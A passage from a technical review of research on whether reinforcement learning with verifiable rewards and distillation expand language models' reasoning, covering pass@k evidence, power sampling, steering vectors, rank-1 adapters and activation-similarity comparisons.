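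The most influential study of this kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and worked out the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include at least one success:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%. A large k can therefore produce a high score on a problem the model rarely solves.

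Trained models outperformed their base models at small k in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, DAPO led Qwen2.5-32B by nearly 30 points at the smallest k but fell behind as k grew. In a controlled run from Qwen2.5-7B, longer training with GRPO widened this contrast between small and large k. The figures are for problems held out from training.

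| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The data from Yue and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on these problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On AIME 2024, a SimpleRL model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 its base model solved. In a sample of a programming benchmark, however, the trained model solved one problem that the starting model had missed.

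Their test of the paths themselves is weaker still. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, using 16 answers to each of two problems. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln(probability) per token, so more predictable answers have lower perplexity. The trained model's answers were as predictable as the base model's own more predictable answers. But an average over all tokens can hide a few decisive ones. If five tokens in a 1,000-token answer have probability 0.001 instead of nearly 1, perplexity rises by only 3.5%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 10¹⁵. Because RLVR changes so few positions, its effect is the kind of difference this test would miss.

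Yue and colleagues tested whether the lack of a KL penalty explains why a trained model loses answers that its base model had. Adding a penalty with coefficient 0.001 left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower, so a penalty this small does not fix the problem. Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. When they raised the trained model's temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens, until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, propose that problems interfere with each other, so that learning to solve some makes correct solutions to others less likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves unreliably but can get right with repeated attempts, where training commits the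 model to one kind of solution too early.

At 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues found that their base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model's lead had again disappeared. The base model with some tokens taken from the trained model solved 67.5%. Its advantage over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, while the interval for its advantage over the base model just includes zero. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within an answer. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate the value of its token choices, because the training that improved them also narrowed the range of its answers.

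### Lucky answers

A model can reach a correct final answer through incorrect reasoning, and the chance that at least one attempt does so grows with k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that ended every attempt with a random number in this range would score 0.1% at pass@1, 23% at pass@256 and 64% at pass@1024. Real models do not guess evenly, so the size of the effect varies from problem to problem. Lucky guesses matter most for the model that fails more often, which is usually the base model.

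To check this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. That left 18 of 30, and the curves still behaved in much the same way. They also read the successful answers to the hardest problems, seven of which the base model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the other six, compared with four of six for the trained model.

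Even careful readers can be too generous, though. One base-model answer that they print as correct is to a question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later treats 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. The model used the right equation, so it wasn't guessing blindly, but its reasoning was unsound.

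Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replaced pass@k with a measure that gives credit only when both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, the same pair as in the cross-sampling experiments. DAPO scored higher on this measure at every k up to 1,024.

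They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. GRPO would then give attempts with correct reasoning an average score of about +1.5, and those with faulty reasoning about −0.4. Training favours correct reasoning as long as it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, even though a right answer gets the same score whichever kind of reasoning produced it.

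This weakens the claim that base models reason as broadly as their trained versions, but trained models also reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) checked the reasoning of a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers only. When correct answers counted only if the reasoning was sound, the model's AIME 2024 score was much lower and seemed to level off near 64 attempts, while its ordinary score kept rising. DAPO's lead also doesn't show that the base model couldn't produce the same sound solutions, since they may have been too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts.

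Programming tasks partly avoid the problem, since a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the curves cross there too. However, the starting models in those experiments had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation, so they were not strictly base models.

### Better answers from the base model by sampling alone

If training only brings out what a base model can already do, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises each complete answer's probability to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. When α is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

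The power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose token A leads to a single completion with total probability 0.40, while token B leads to three completions with probability 0.20 each. Lowering the temperature to match α = 2 squares the totals, 0.40 and 0.60, and gives B a 69% probability. The power distribution squares the probability of each completion before adding, which gives 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, so A gets 57%. It favours tokens that lead to a few very likely completions over tokens that lead to many moderately likely ones.

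No one can compute this distribution directly for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version without checking whether the answer is right, using a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH-500, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

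| Model, accuracy on MATH-500 | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovers over 85% of the gain from training, and on a programming benchmark it beats the GRPO models, which had trained only on mathematics. Its pass@k is also higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. GRPO hardly improved the Phi model, so we can learn little about training in general from that result. Low temperature alone accounts for more than half of the Qwen gains, so a large part of what training adds here is just less random sampling.

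The later *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that the power distribution departs from the base model mainly at a sparse, clustered set of positions where the model is uncertain, so sparse changes in token choice can arise without any change to the weights.

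The method has done much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues ran it on their base models with the same 8,192-token limit they gave the trained models. On MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain, partly because they measured from a stronger starting point, the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, while borrowing tokens or using the trained model outright scored 5 to 14 points higher. The share of responses ending in repetition also rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and more responses never reached a final answer.

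The failure is evidence against the idea that RLVR merely sharpens what the base model finds likely, but not against ideal reweighting, which depends on the reward. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.02 under the base model and a right one has 0.01. Power sampling makes the wrong answer even more likely relative to the right one, while reweighting by reward favours the right one. Both methods favour the right answer when the base model's most likely reasoning is correct, which happens more often on MATH-500 than on AIME.

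### Longer and staged training

Most of the trained models in the pass@k studies had only a few hundred steps of training in one subject. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged some decline in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single domain and ended before the models could really explore.

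*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes such training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trainers kept a small KL penalty but periodically updated the reference model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's trainers did. Accuracy at one attempt (pass@1) rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these gains cannot show whether any solutions were new. The starting point was also a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, so even a clear expansion would be relative to a distilled model rather than a raw base model.

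*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to stop training from destroying solutions the base model already has, but doesn't claim to find new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can expand the boundary if it has some outside structure. In ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, over 98% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no correct one. A curriculum could help by letting the model earn reward on intermediate steps before it can solve the full problem.

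The evidence so far indicates that standard RLVR on Qwen models makes solutions far more reliable. If only final answers are checked, it adds few or no problems to those the base model can solve in a few hundred attempts, and it may remove some. The trained model does better when solutions are judged on whether their reasoning is sound. These findings may not hold for other base models, since Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model kept a large lead over its base model at 128 attempts. They also don't establish what longer or better-staged training could do.

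### What reachable solutions imply about hidden modes

Whether a solution was within the base model's reach depends on the probabilities the model gave to texts. Knowing those probabilities leaves mostly open whether training created a mode, because that depends on the activity that produces the texts.

Suppose that a base model finds a certain proof once in 500 attempts and the trained model finds it in half its attempts. Training may have shifted a few token preferences, or it may have built an internal mode that keeps the model working in the right way for pages at a time. Either change would make the rare proof common, and pass@500 would be much the same. The effect of "Alright" shows how closely token choices and modes can be linked. Forcing that one word changed the base model's accuracy over thousands of later tokens, which suggests that the base model already has different ways of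 continuing a solution and that text can select among them.

A solution far outside the base model's reach would not prove that a new mode exists either. If a path has 20 decision points, and the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 at each, it would follow the whole path about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raised each probability to 0.9, the model would follow the path 12% of the time. Training would have to raise the probabilities in stages, because the base model would almost never sample the whole path, but every token on the path would be one to which the base model already gave a probability of 0.1.

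The debate is more useful for choosing which models to study. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, unlike the RLVR models, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested. They attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from the stronger teacher. If new internal modes accompany new kinds of solution, they are more likely to be found in distilled models, which are mostly what Harrasse and colleagues studied.

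## Does training add new internal mechanisms or teach when to use old ones?

Models trained by reinforcement learning alone seem mainly to learn when to use abilities the base model already has. Distilled models are harder to explain this way, because the internal signals they reuse from the base model lead to behavior the base model doesn't show. The evidence comes from experiments that directly change a model's activations or weights. In the largest of these, the trained model still helps guide the base model's answers.

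### A direction that makes only one model backtrack

Backtracking means giving up on a line of reasoning and trying another, which reasoning models often signal with "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model trained from it. They used a steering vector, a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change the model's behavior.

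They computed the vector in four steps.

1. The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and another language model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences that backtracked.
2. The base model read these traces by teacher forcing, and the researchers recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32.
3. They averaged the activations over a short window about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence.
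4. They subtracted the average activation over the full set of traces.

The base model had no reasoning training, so the vector must reflect something it already computes when it processes such text. The window also ends before the backtracking starts, so the vector isn't just a record of the word "Wait".

Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The same vector had no such effect on the base model. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). That vector didn't make the base model backtrack either.

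Ward and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. They converted the vector into token scores, as the last layer would, and found that it doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Other disturbances, such as random noise or a vector computed from deductive steps, had much smaller effects, although noise made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

Both models therefore seem to represent the signal at layer 10, but only the distilled model backtracks in response. If so, the important difference is how the later layers use the signal. This is why Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation instead of building the whole behavior from scratch.

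The asymmetry could also arise just because the distilled model was already more likely to write "Wait". Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of "Wait" by 20 in both models. If the word had a probability of 2% at some point in the distilled model, it would rise to 29%. If it had a probability of 0.01% in the base model, it would rise to only 0.2%, which would barely change how often the word appears in the output. The later layers could then respond to the vector in the same way in both models, and training could have changed only how likely "Wait" was to begin with. Comparing how much the vector changes the log-odds of "Wait" in each model on identical text would help to settle this.

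Counting words is also a rough way to detect backtracking. At the strongest steering the researchers checked, GPT-4o judged that fewer than half of the sentences marked by the keyword were backtracking, but the researchers' own reading accepted about 83% of the marked sentences. More backtracking also need not mean better reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, inserting "Wait" made answers much worse.

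The direction is at most one part of the mechanism. It is active through much of the distilled model's ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues write in a post about the work that they don't know what concept it represents, having tried "uncertainty" and other ideas without a clear result. They present the finding only as proof that such representations exist in a base model.

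*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also found that supervised training on reasoning traces reused existing features. It used a different method, crosscoders, which learn one list of features from two models' activations and so show which features the models share. According to its abstract, training repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had. Preventing training from changing the shared features eliminated the reasoning ability, while protecting the base-only features left it intact. But steering the base model with the features identified as important for reasoning raised its performance by only 3.46%, so existing features may be necessary for reasoning without being enough to produce it in the base model.

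### A small change to the weights

If training mostly reuses what the base model has, a small change to the weights might be enough. One way to test this is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest possible size, the correction to a matrix W consists of two vectors, a and b:

> output = Wx + (a · x) b

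Here x is the matrix's input. The adapter computes a · x, which measures how far x points along a, and adds b to the output in proportion to it. Each adapter therefore produces one number at each token, which researchers can read like a detector's output.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, attached adapters of this kind to all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the 448 adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The researchers trained the adapters on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the result with fine-tuning all the weights.

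| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapters | All weights | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On AIME, the adapters gained 8 problems and full fine-tuning gained 11, so that percentage is imprecise. The training was distillation into a model already tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning ability was present after pretraining, or how RLVR changes a model.

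Many of the adapters responded to a recognisable kind of text. One responded consistently to "Wait", and another to single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics. A language model read the examples that most strongly activated each adapter and judged that 22% of the adapters had one clear meaning. Adapters were about as likely as ordinary neurons to have a single meaning, but they responded more often to reasoning phrases, mathematical symbols and statements of answers.

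The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers together to find finer distinctions. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, called features, and reconstructs each vector from only a few of them. About 2,000 features were in use after training, and the language model classified 62% of them as having one clear meaning. One feature responded to hesitations such as "Hmm".

A readable signal need not control behavior, though. An adapter that responds to the word "Wait" may be reacting to a decision the model has already made. Ward, Riechers and Shai tried steering the model along the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then backtracked very often.

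Removing adapters gave firmer evidence about where the gain comes from. The model still did better than before training when the attention adapters were removed. Removing the adapters on the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) severely reduced its performance, which on one benchmark fell below its level before training. The adapters were trained to work together, so removing a whole group may do more harm than just losing what that group contributes.

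These small corrections recover most of the gain, which suggests that the tuned model still relies heavily on computations stored in the original weights. But 448 corrections spread over 64 layers can interact in complicated ways, so their small size doesn't show that they only control when the model uses an existing skill.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues tested that claim more directly by trying to reproduce a reasoning model's performance in its base model, a method they call constructive model diffing. The base model's activations, with steering vectors added, provide the reasoning mechanisms, and the reasoning model provides the heuristics for when to use them. If the combination performs well, the base model can probably already carry out most of the reasoning steps.

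#### Sorting sentences into categories

The method begins with a sparse autoencoder that sorts the sentences in a reasoning model's traces. For each sentence, the researchers average the activations of its tokens into one vector x. The autoencoder then computes

> z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁))
> x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line scores every category and keeps only the K highest scores. The second line adds those categories' directions, weighted by their scores, to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. The October 2025 version used K = 3, so each sentence could belong to up to three categories.

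Autoencoders for language models usually have more features than the activation has dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues used only 5 to 15 features in the final version, so that each would capture a common type of sentence. They used a language model to name each type from examples. The types for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Arithmetic Computation", "Stating Known Equations" and "Answer Declarations".

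Another of its categories is "Legal Findings and Conclusions", which suggests that the autoencoder sorts sentences partly by subject and not only by their function in reasoning. Another weakness, mentioned in the October version, is that the learned directions for different categories were almost parallel, with cosine similarities near 1. The researchers therefore stopped using cosine similarity to measure how distinct the categories were and instead asked a language model to compare their descriptions, which can be clearly distinct even if the directions are not.

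The autoencoder also treats each sentence separately, without regard to order, so finding ten types of sentence does not show that the model stays in one type for several sentences, which the mode account requires.

#### Training the category vectors

The researchers next trained one steering vector for each category, using 9,794 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The trained model wrote a trace of up to 2,048 tokens for each question, and the base model predicted each token from the trace's preceding tokens (teacher forcing). The researchers used every position where the base model's most likely token differed from the one in the trace as a training example. They assigned each example a category by passing the trained model's activation at that position through the autoencoder.

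At a position with category c, the method changes the base model's activation h to

> h + α(h, c) × V(c)

V(c) is the vector for category c, and the number α sets the strength of the push. A small neural network calculates α from h and c. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to make the token in the trace more likely, while the base model's weights stay fixed.

The strength network makes the method more complex than "one vector per skill" suggests. A Qwen2.5-1.5B activation has 1,536 numbers, so ten category vectors would contain about 15,000, while the first layer of the strength network alone would have about 790,000 weights. The network can reduce an intervention to almost nothing in one context and make it large in another, so it also learns something about when to intervene.

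#### Running the hybrid

To answer a question, the hybrid repeats a short procedure for each token.

1. Both models read the text so far.
2. If they agree on the next token, the base model continues without any change.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activation to choose a category. The program adds the matching vector to the base model's activation, and the base model produces the token.

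The procedure resembles cross-sampling, except that the base model computes the token after a push instead of copying it from the trained model. In one published example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this looked too low, and then proposed a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. These values give the correct answer, 17, which the base model didn't reach on its own. The example shows that the hybrid can reject a bad result, but it neither derived the values nor proved that no others do better.

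### What the hybrids recovered

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of base and trained models and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models each hybrid recovered. They tested the hybrids on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), MATH-500, and 1,000 further competition-style questions.

| Training | Models | Share of the gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
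| RLVR | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | about 76% | 5% to 12% |
| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B, 8B, 14B and 32B | about 11% | 12% to 24% |
| Both | QwQ-32B | about 20% | 22% to 29% |

The figure for distilled models covers GSM8K and MATH-500, and it drops to about 8.5% when the third test is included. The hybrids for distilled models received more steering than those for the RLVR models but gained much less, so too little steering can't explain the difference. Three of the nine pairs also share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes differences between base models a less likely explanation.

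A natural interpretation is that RLVR teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds mechanisms that the base model lacks. This fits the earlier evidence that distillation changes predictions at many more positions than RLVR does, and that distilled models solve problems their base models fail to solve even in many attempts.

A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one. A distilled model might use old mechanisms in combinations that 5 to 15 vectors cannot reproduce. It also copies its teacher's phrasing, so many disagreements may concern style. For the distilled 14B model on MATH-500, 82% of the steered positions were for restating the problem, 17% for remarks about the model's own thinking, and less than 1% for numerical calculation. A hybrid steered this way might gain little even if its base model had every mechanism it needed.

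The 2,048-token limit could also contribute to the low recovery. Distilled models can write much longer traces, in which case the training examples would leave out later checks and corrections. Repeating the experiment with longer traces and more vectors would show whether the low recovery comes from distillation or from the method's limits.

Reuse without reconstruction also fits the backtracking experiment. Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version are one of the four distilled pairs here. If distillation changed how Llama's later layers respond to a signal the base model already has, adding that signal to the base model wouldn't reproduce the behavior. The category vectors might be able to produce the same token by another route, but the base model may have no good one. A distilled model could therefore contain mostly old representations and still have new mechanisms that use them.

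#### What counts as an existing mechanism

The 76% for RLVR models is impressive, but the most common steering categories are ordinary. On MATH-500, the 32B hybrid used steering most often for calculation, and the 0.5B hybrid for algebra and for announcing answers. Neither checking nor backtracking was among the three most common categories for any of the four RLVR pairs. The average is therefore better evidence about whether a base model can be steered into calculating and finishing its answers than about more distinctive reasoning behaviors like checking and backtracking.

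The difference in prompts strengthens this concern. The base model and the hybrid were asked only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt short so that any reasoning would come from the steering vectors. But the gap between the base and reasoning models then includes whatever the instruction alone would have added, and the vectors could recover that part by making the base model write out its work. Giving the base model the same instruction would measure the instruction's effect.

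Training also gave noticeably different results from run to run. The researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that did best on 788 held-out questions. Using separate questions for this choice avoids fitting the final tests, but the published scores still come from the best of three runs rather than a typical one.

### Why the October 2025 results looked different

The first version of the study drew a broader conclusion from less suitable models. It tested four distilled models and QwQ-32B, which it described as trained with RLVR, and used the result to argue that RLVR mainly teaches when to apply existing skills. The final version classifies QwQ as trained with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, and bases the comparison on four Open-Reasoner-Zero models instead.

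The results also changed. In the October version, the QwQ hybrid recovered 91% of the gap on MATH-500, and the hybrids for the distilled 14B and 32B models recovered 58% and 57%. The later averages are far lower, at about 20% for QwQ and 11% for distilled models. Someone who read only the October version would probably conclude that distillation, too, teaches a model to use mechanisms it already has.

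The earlier hybrid gave the trained model more direct control. At each steered position, the program tried several strengths for the vector and, for the smaller models, several spans of recent tokens. It then kept the resulting token to which the trained model assigned the highest probability. The program tried 50 combinations for models up to 14B and six for the 32B base.

Trying more combinations raised the 14B hybrid's score from 69.4% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 89.6% to 93.0% on GSM8K. With fewer combinations, the hybrid did worse on GSM8K than the base model, which scored 90.8%. Some of the apparent success of steering therefore came from letting the trained model choose among several proposed tokens. The final version replaces this search with the small network that calculates the strength.

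The two versions also differed in other ways. The October prompt asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step, while the final prompt did not. The October version also trained its vectors on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and added a general "bias vector" that the later training procedure doesn't include. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two sets of results cannot show which change caused the drop.

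### How much did the categories and the timing matter?

The controls in the October version suggest that the general vector produced most of the QwQ hybrid's improvement. Venhoff and colleagues trained this vector on randomly chosen passages from the reasoning model's traces to capture what the passages have in common, such as writing in the first person. The vector contains no information about which reasoning step should come next. They removed or scrambled parts of the hybrid and tested it on MATH-500.

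| What the base model received | Accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| The general vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| The general vector and random category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| The general vector and trained category vectors, with the category chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| The full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| (QwQ-32B alone) | 86.4% | 100% |

Using the right category vectors in the right places added about 7 points, or 30% of the gap, which is too large to dismiss. But a vector that doesn't distinguish between kinds of reasoning added nearly twice as much. The three reduced versions differ by only one point, so there is no sign that trained category vectors help when their categories are random. For comparison, the same study reports two scores for the unsteered 32B base model on this benchmark, 59.4% and 63.4%, which differ by 4 points.

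These controls support a modest version of the claim that training teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. Choosing the right category for each step helps, but much of the gain in this experiment came from a general push towards the trained model's way of writing. This push is more like putting the base model into a different overall state than teaching it when to use individual skills. It also resembles the earlier result in which forcing an answer to start with "Alright" improved the rest of it.

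These percentages don't apply to the final hybrid, which has no general vector and steers only where the models disagree. The closest equivalent control would be a single vector trained on all disagreements and used at the same positions. The final version doesn't include this control, so the 76% recovered for RLVR models doesn't show how much depends on separate reasoning mechanisms. If a single vector recovered most of the gap, the categories would be largely unnecessary, even though the base model would still be producing the steps.

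### How much does the trained model contribute?

The hybrid runs the trained model at every token, so it is not an independent base model that has learned a few simple rules. It uses the trained model's prediction to decide whether to intervene and the trained model's activation to choose the category. The category vectors also come from training the base model to predict the trained model's next token. If steering worked perfectly, the hybrid would write the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, making it equivalent to cross-sampling.

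The earlier cross-sampling results therefore make a high recovery unsurprising. The hybrid adds evidence about how the base model can produce the trained model's tokens. Steering the base model's activations along a small set of directions, with adjustable strength, is enough to produce useful continuations. Cross-sampling doesn't provide this evidence, because it could have succeeded even if the base model had no internal way to produce the borrowed tokens.

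In October, Venhoff and colleagues offered another defence, arguing that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems, so the vectors must activate real reasoning modes. But the hybrid also receives information through the choices of where to steer and which vector to use. For example, it might steer 120 positions in a 1,000-token answer and choose among 15 categories each time.

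- Choosing one of 15 equally likely categories conveys about 3.9 bits, which makes about 470 bits for 120 choices.
- The positions of the interventions can convey about 530 bits more.

The trained model's choices can therefore carry up to about 1,000 bits, while an AIME answer between 0 and 999 takes only 10. Nothing suggests that the models use the categories as a secret code. The calculation shows only that having few vectors doesn't limit how much guidance the trained model can give. Each vector also acts on the base model's current activation, which already favours certain tokens for the problem, so the trained model may need to do little more than choose among them.

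Like cross-sampling, the hybrid is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the steps. It is much weaker evidence about what training added to the reasoning model, because any lasting mode in that model would still be active at every token.

### Is a rule for when to check a kind of mode?

Training can teach a model when to check its work simply by reweighting token probabilities. Suppose a base model sometimes writes "Let me check" after a calculation, and checking helps mainly after long calculations. Training could make that phrase more likely only after long calculations. The network would need to recognise those cases, but it would not need a new internal state that lasts through the check. Once the phrase is in the text, the base model's existing weights could carry out the check.

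The hybrid can't show whether such a change is reweighting in the strict sense defined earlier, because it is trained to match the trained model's next token, not to solve the problem. A rule trained this way could copy a habit both where it helps and where it doesn't.

The same rule could also be part of a mode. A model might detect a doubtful result and then remain cautious for several sentences, checking each new step more carefully and resisting the first answer it finds. The rule would determine when the model enters the mode, and the mode would affect what follows. We could distinguish this from the rule alone only if, on identical text, the fine-tuned model stayed more cautious than the words "Let me check" already make the base model.

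The backtracking direction may lie between these two cases. It comes from the base model's activations, which suggests that the signal existed before fine-tuning, but its effect in the distilled model suggests that fine-tuning gave the signal a new use. That use could be to change one token or to start a long period of caution, and we can't tell which by counting how often the model writes "wait" and "hmm".

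Replacing the trained model in the hybrid with a classifier would help separate some of these possibilities. The classifier would learn to choose the timing and the category from the base model's activations alone. If this hybrid kept most of the gain, the base model would already represent when each step is useful, and training would mainly need to connect that information to the model's choices. If most of the gain disappeared, that would mean the trained model computes something more about timing, either afresh at each decision or in a state it carries from one step to the next.

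## How far do the weights and the layout of hidden states move?

RLVR changes a model's activations on a given text much less than distillation does. It also leaves more of the stored weights unchanged, although part of that difference comes from numerical rounding. These measurements put an upper limit on how much RLVR could have reorganised the models tested. They don't show whether a trained model has new modes, because they ignore the order of its activations.

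### Comparing activations on identical text

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It tests whether reasoning models are better starting points for embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Engineers often build embedding models from language models. Starting from the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of the original made almost no difference on a multilingual benchmark, where the resulting embedding models scored 54.5 and 54.7 respectively. With a supervised pair, Qwen3-0.6B and its base, starting from the reasoning model lowered the score from 53.5 to 41.5, though it slightly raised the scores on two other benchmarks.

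To find out why, Chan and colleagues compared the underlying language models by teacher forcing. Qwen3-32B wrote solutions to 57 hard competition problems, and a checker accepted 32 of them. The researchers ran both models of each pair over such traces and recorded the activations at every layer and token. The main distillation pair is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model trained from it. The main RLVR pair is that distilled model and the ProRL model trained from it, so this comparison starts after distillation.

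They measured similarity at three levels, which they call representation, geometry and function.

The representation level concerns the individual numbers in an activation, and whether each number still carries the same information after training. The method finds the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. In each row of the rotation matrix, the squared entries add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities:

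> score = 1 − (average entropy of the rows) / ln D

D, the length of the activation, is 1,536 here. The score is 1 if every number in one model matches a single number in the other, and 0 if each is spread evenly over all the numbers in the other. Splitting each number equally between two numbers in the other model would give 0.91, and a random rotation would give about 0.10.

The geometry level ignores rotations and looks at which activations lie close together. For the global layout, Chan and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure builds a table K for each model, holding the similarity of every pair of token positions, and then compares the two tables:

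> CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

After centring, the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. CKA is 1 if the layouts are the same apart from rotation and overall size. For the local layout, each position's score is the number of its k nearest neighbours shared by both models, divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

| Measure | Distillation pair | RLVR pair (ProRL) |
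|---|---|---|
| Matching of individual numbers, mathematics traces | 0.108 | 0.161 |
| Matching of individual numbers, general questions | 0.223 | 0.834 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 5 | 0.052 | 0.455 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.068 | 0.484 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 50 | 0.132 | 0.577 |

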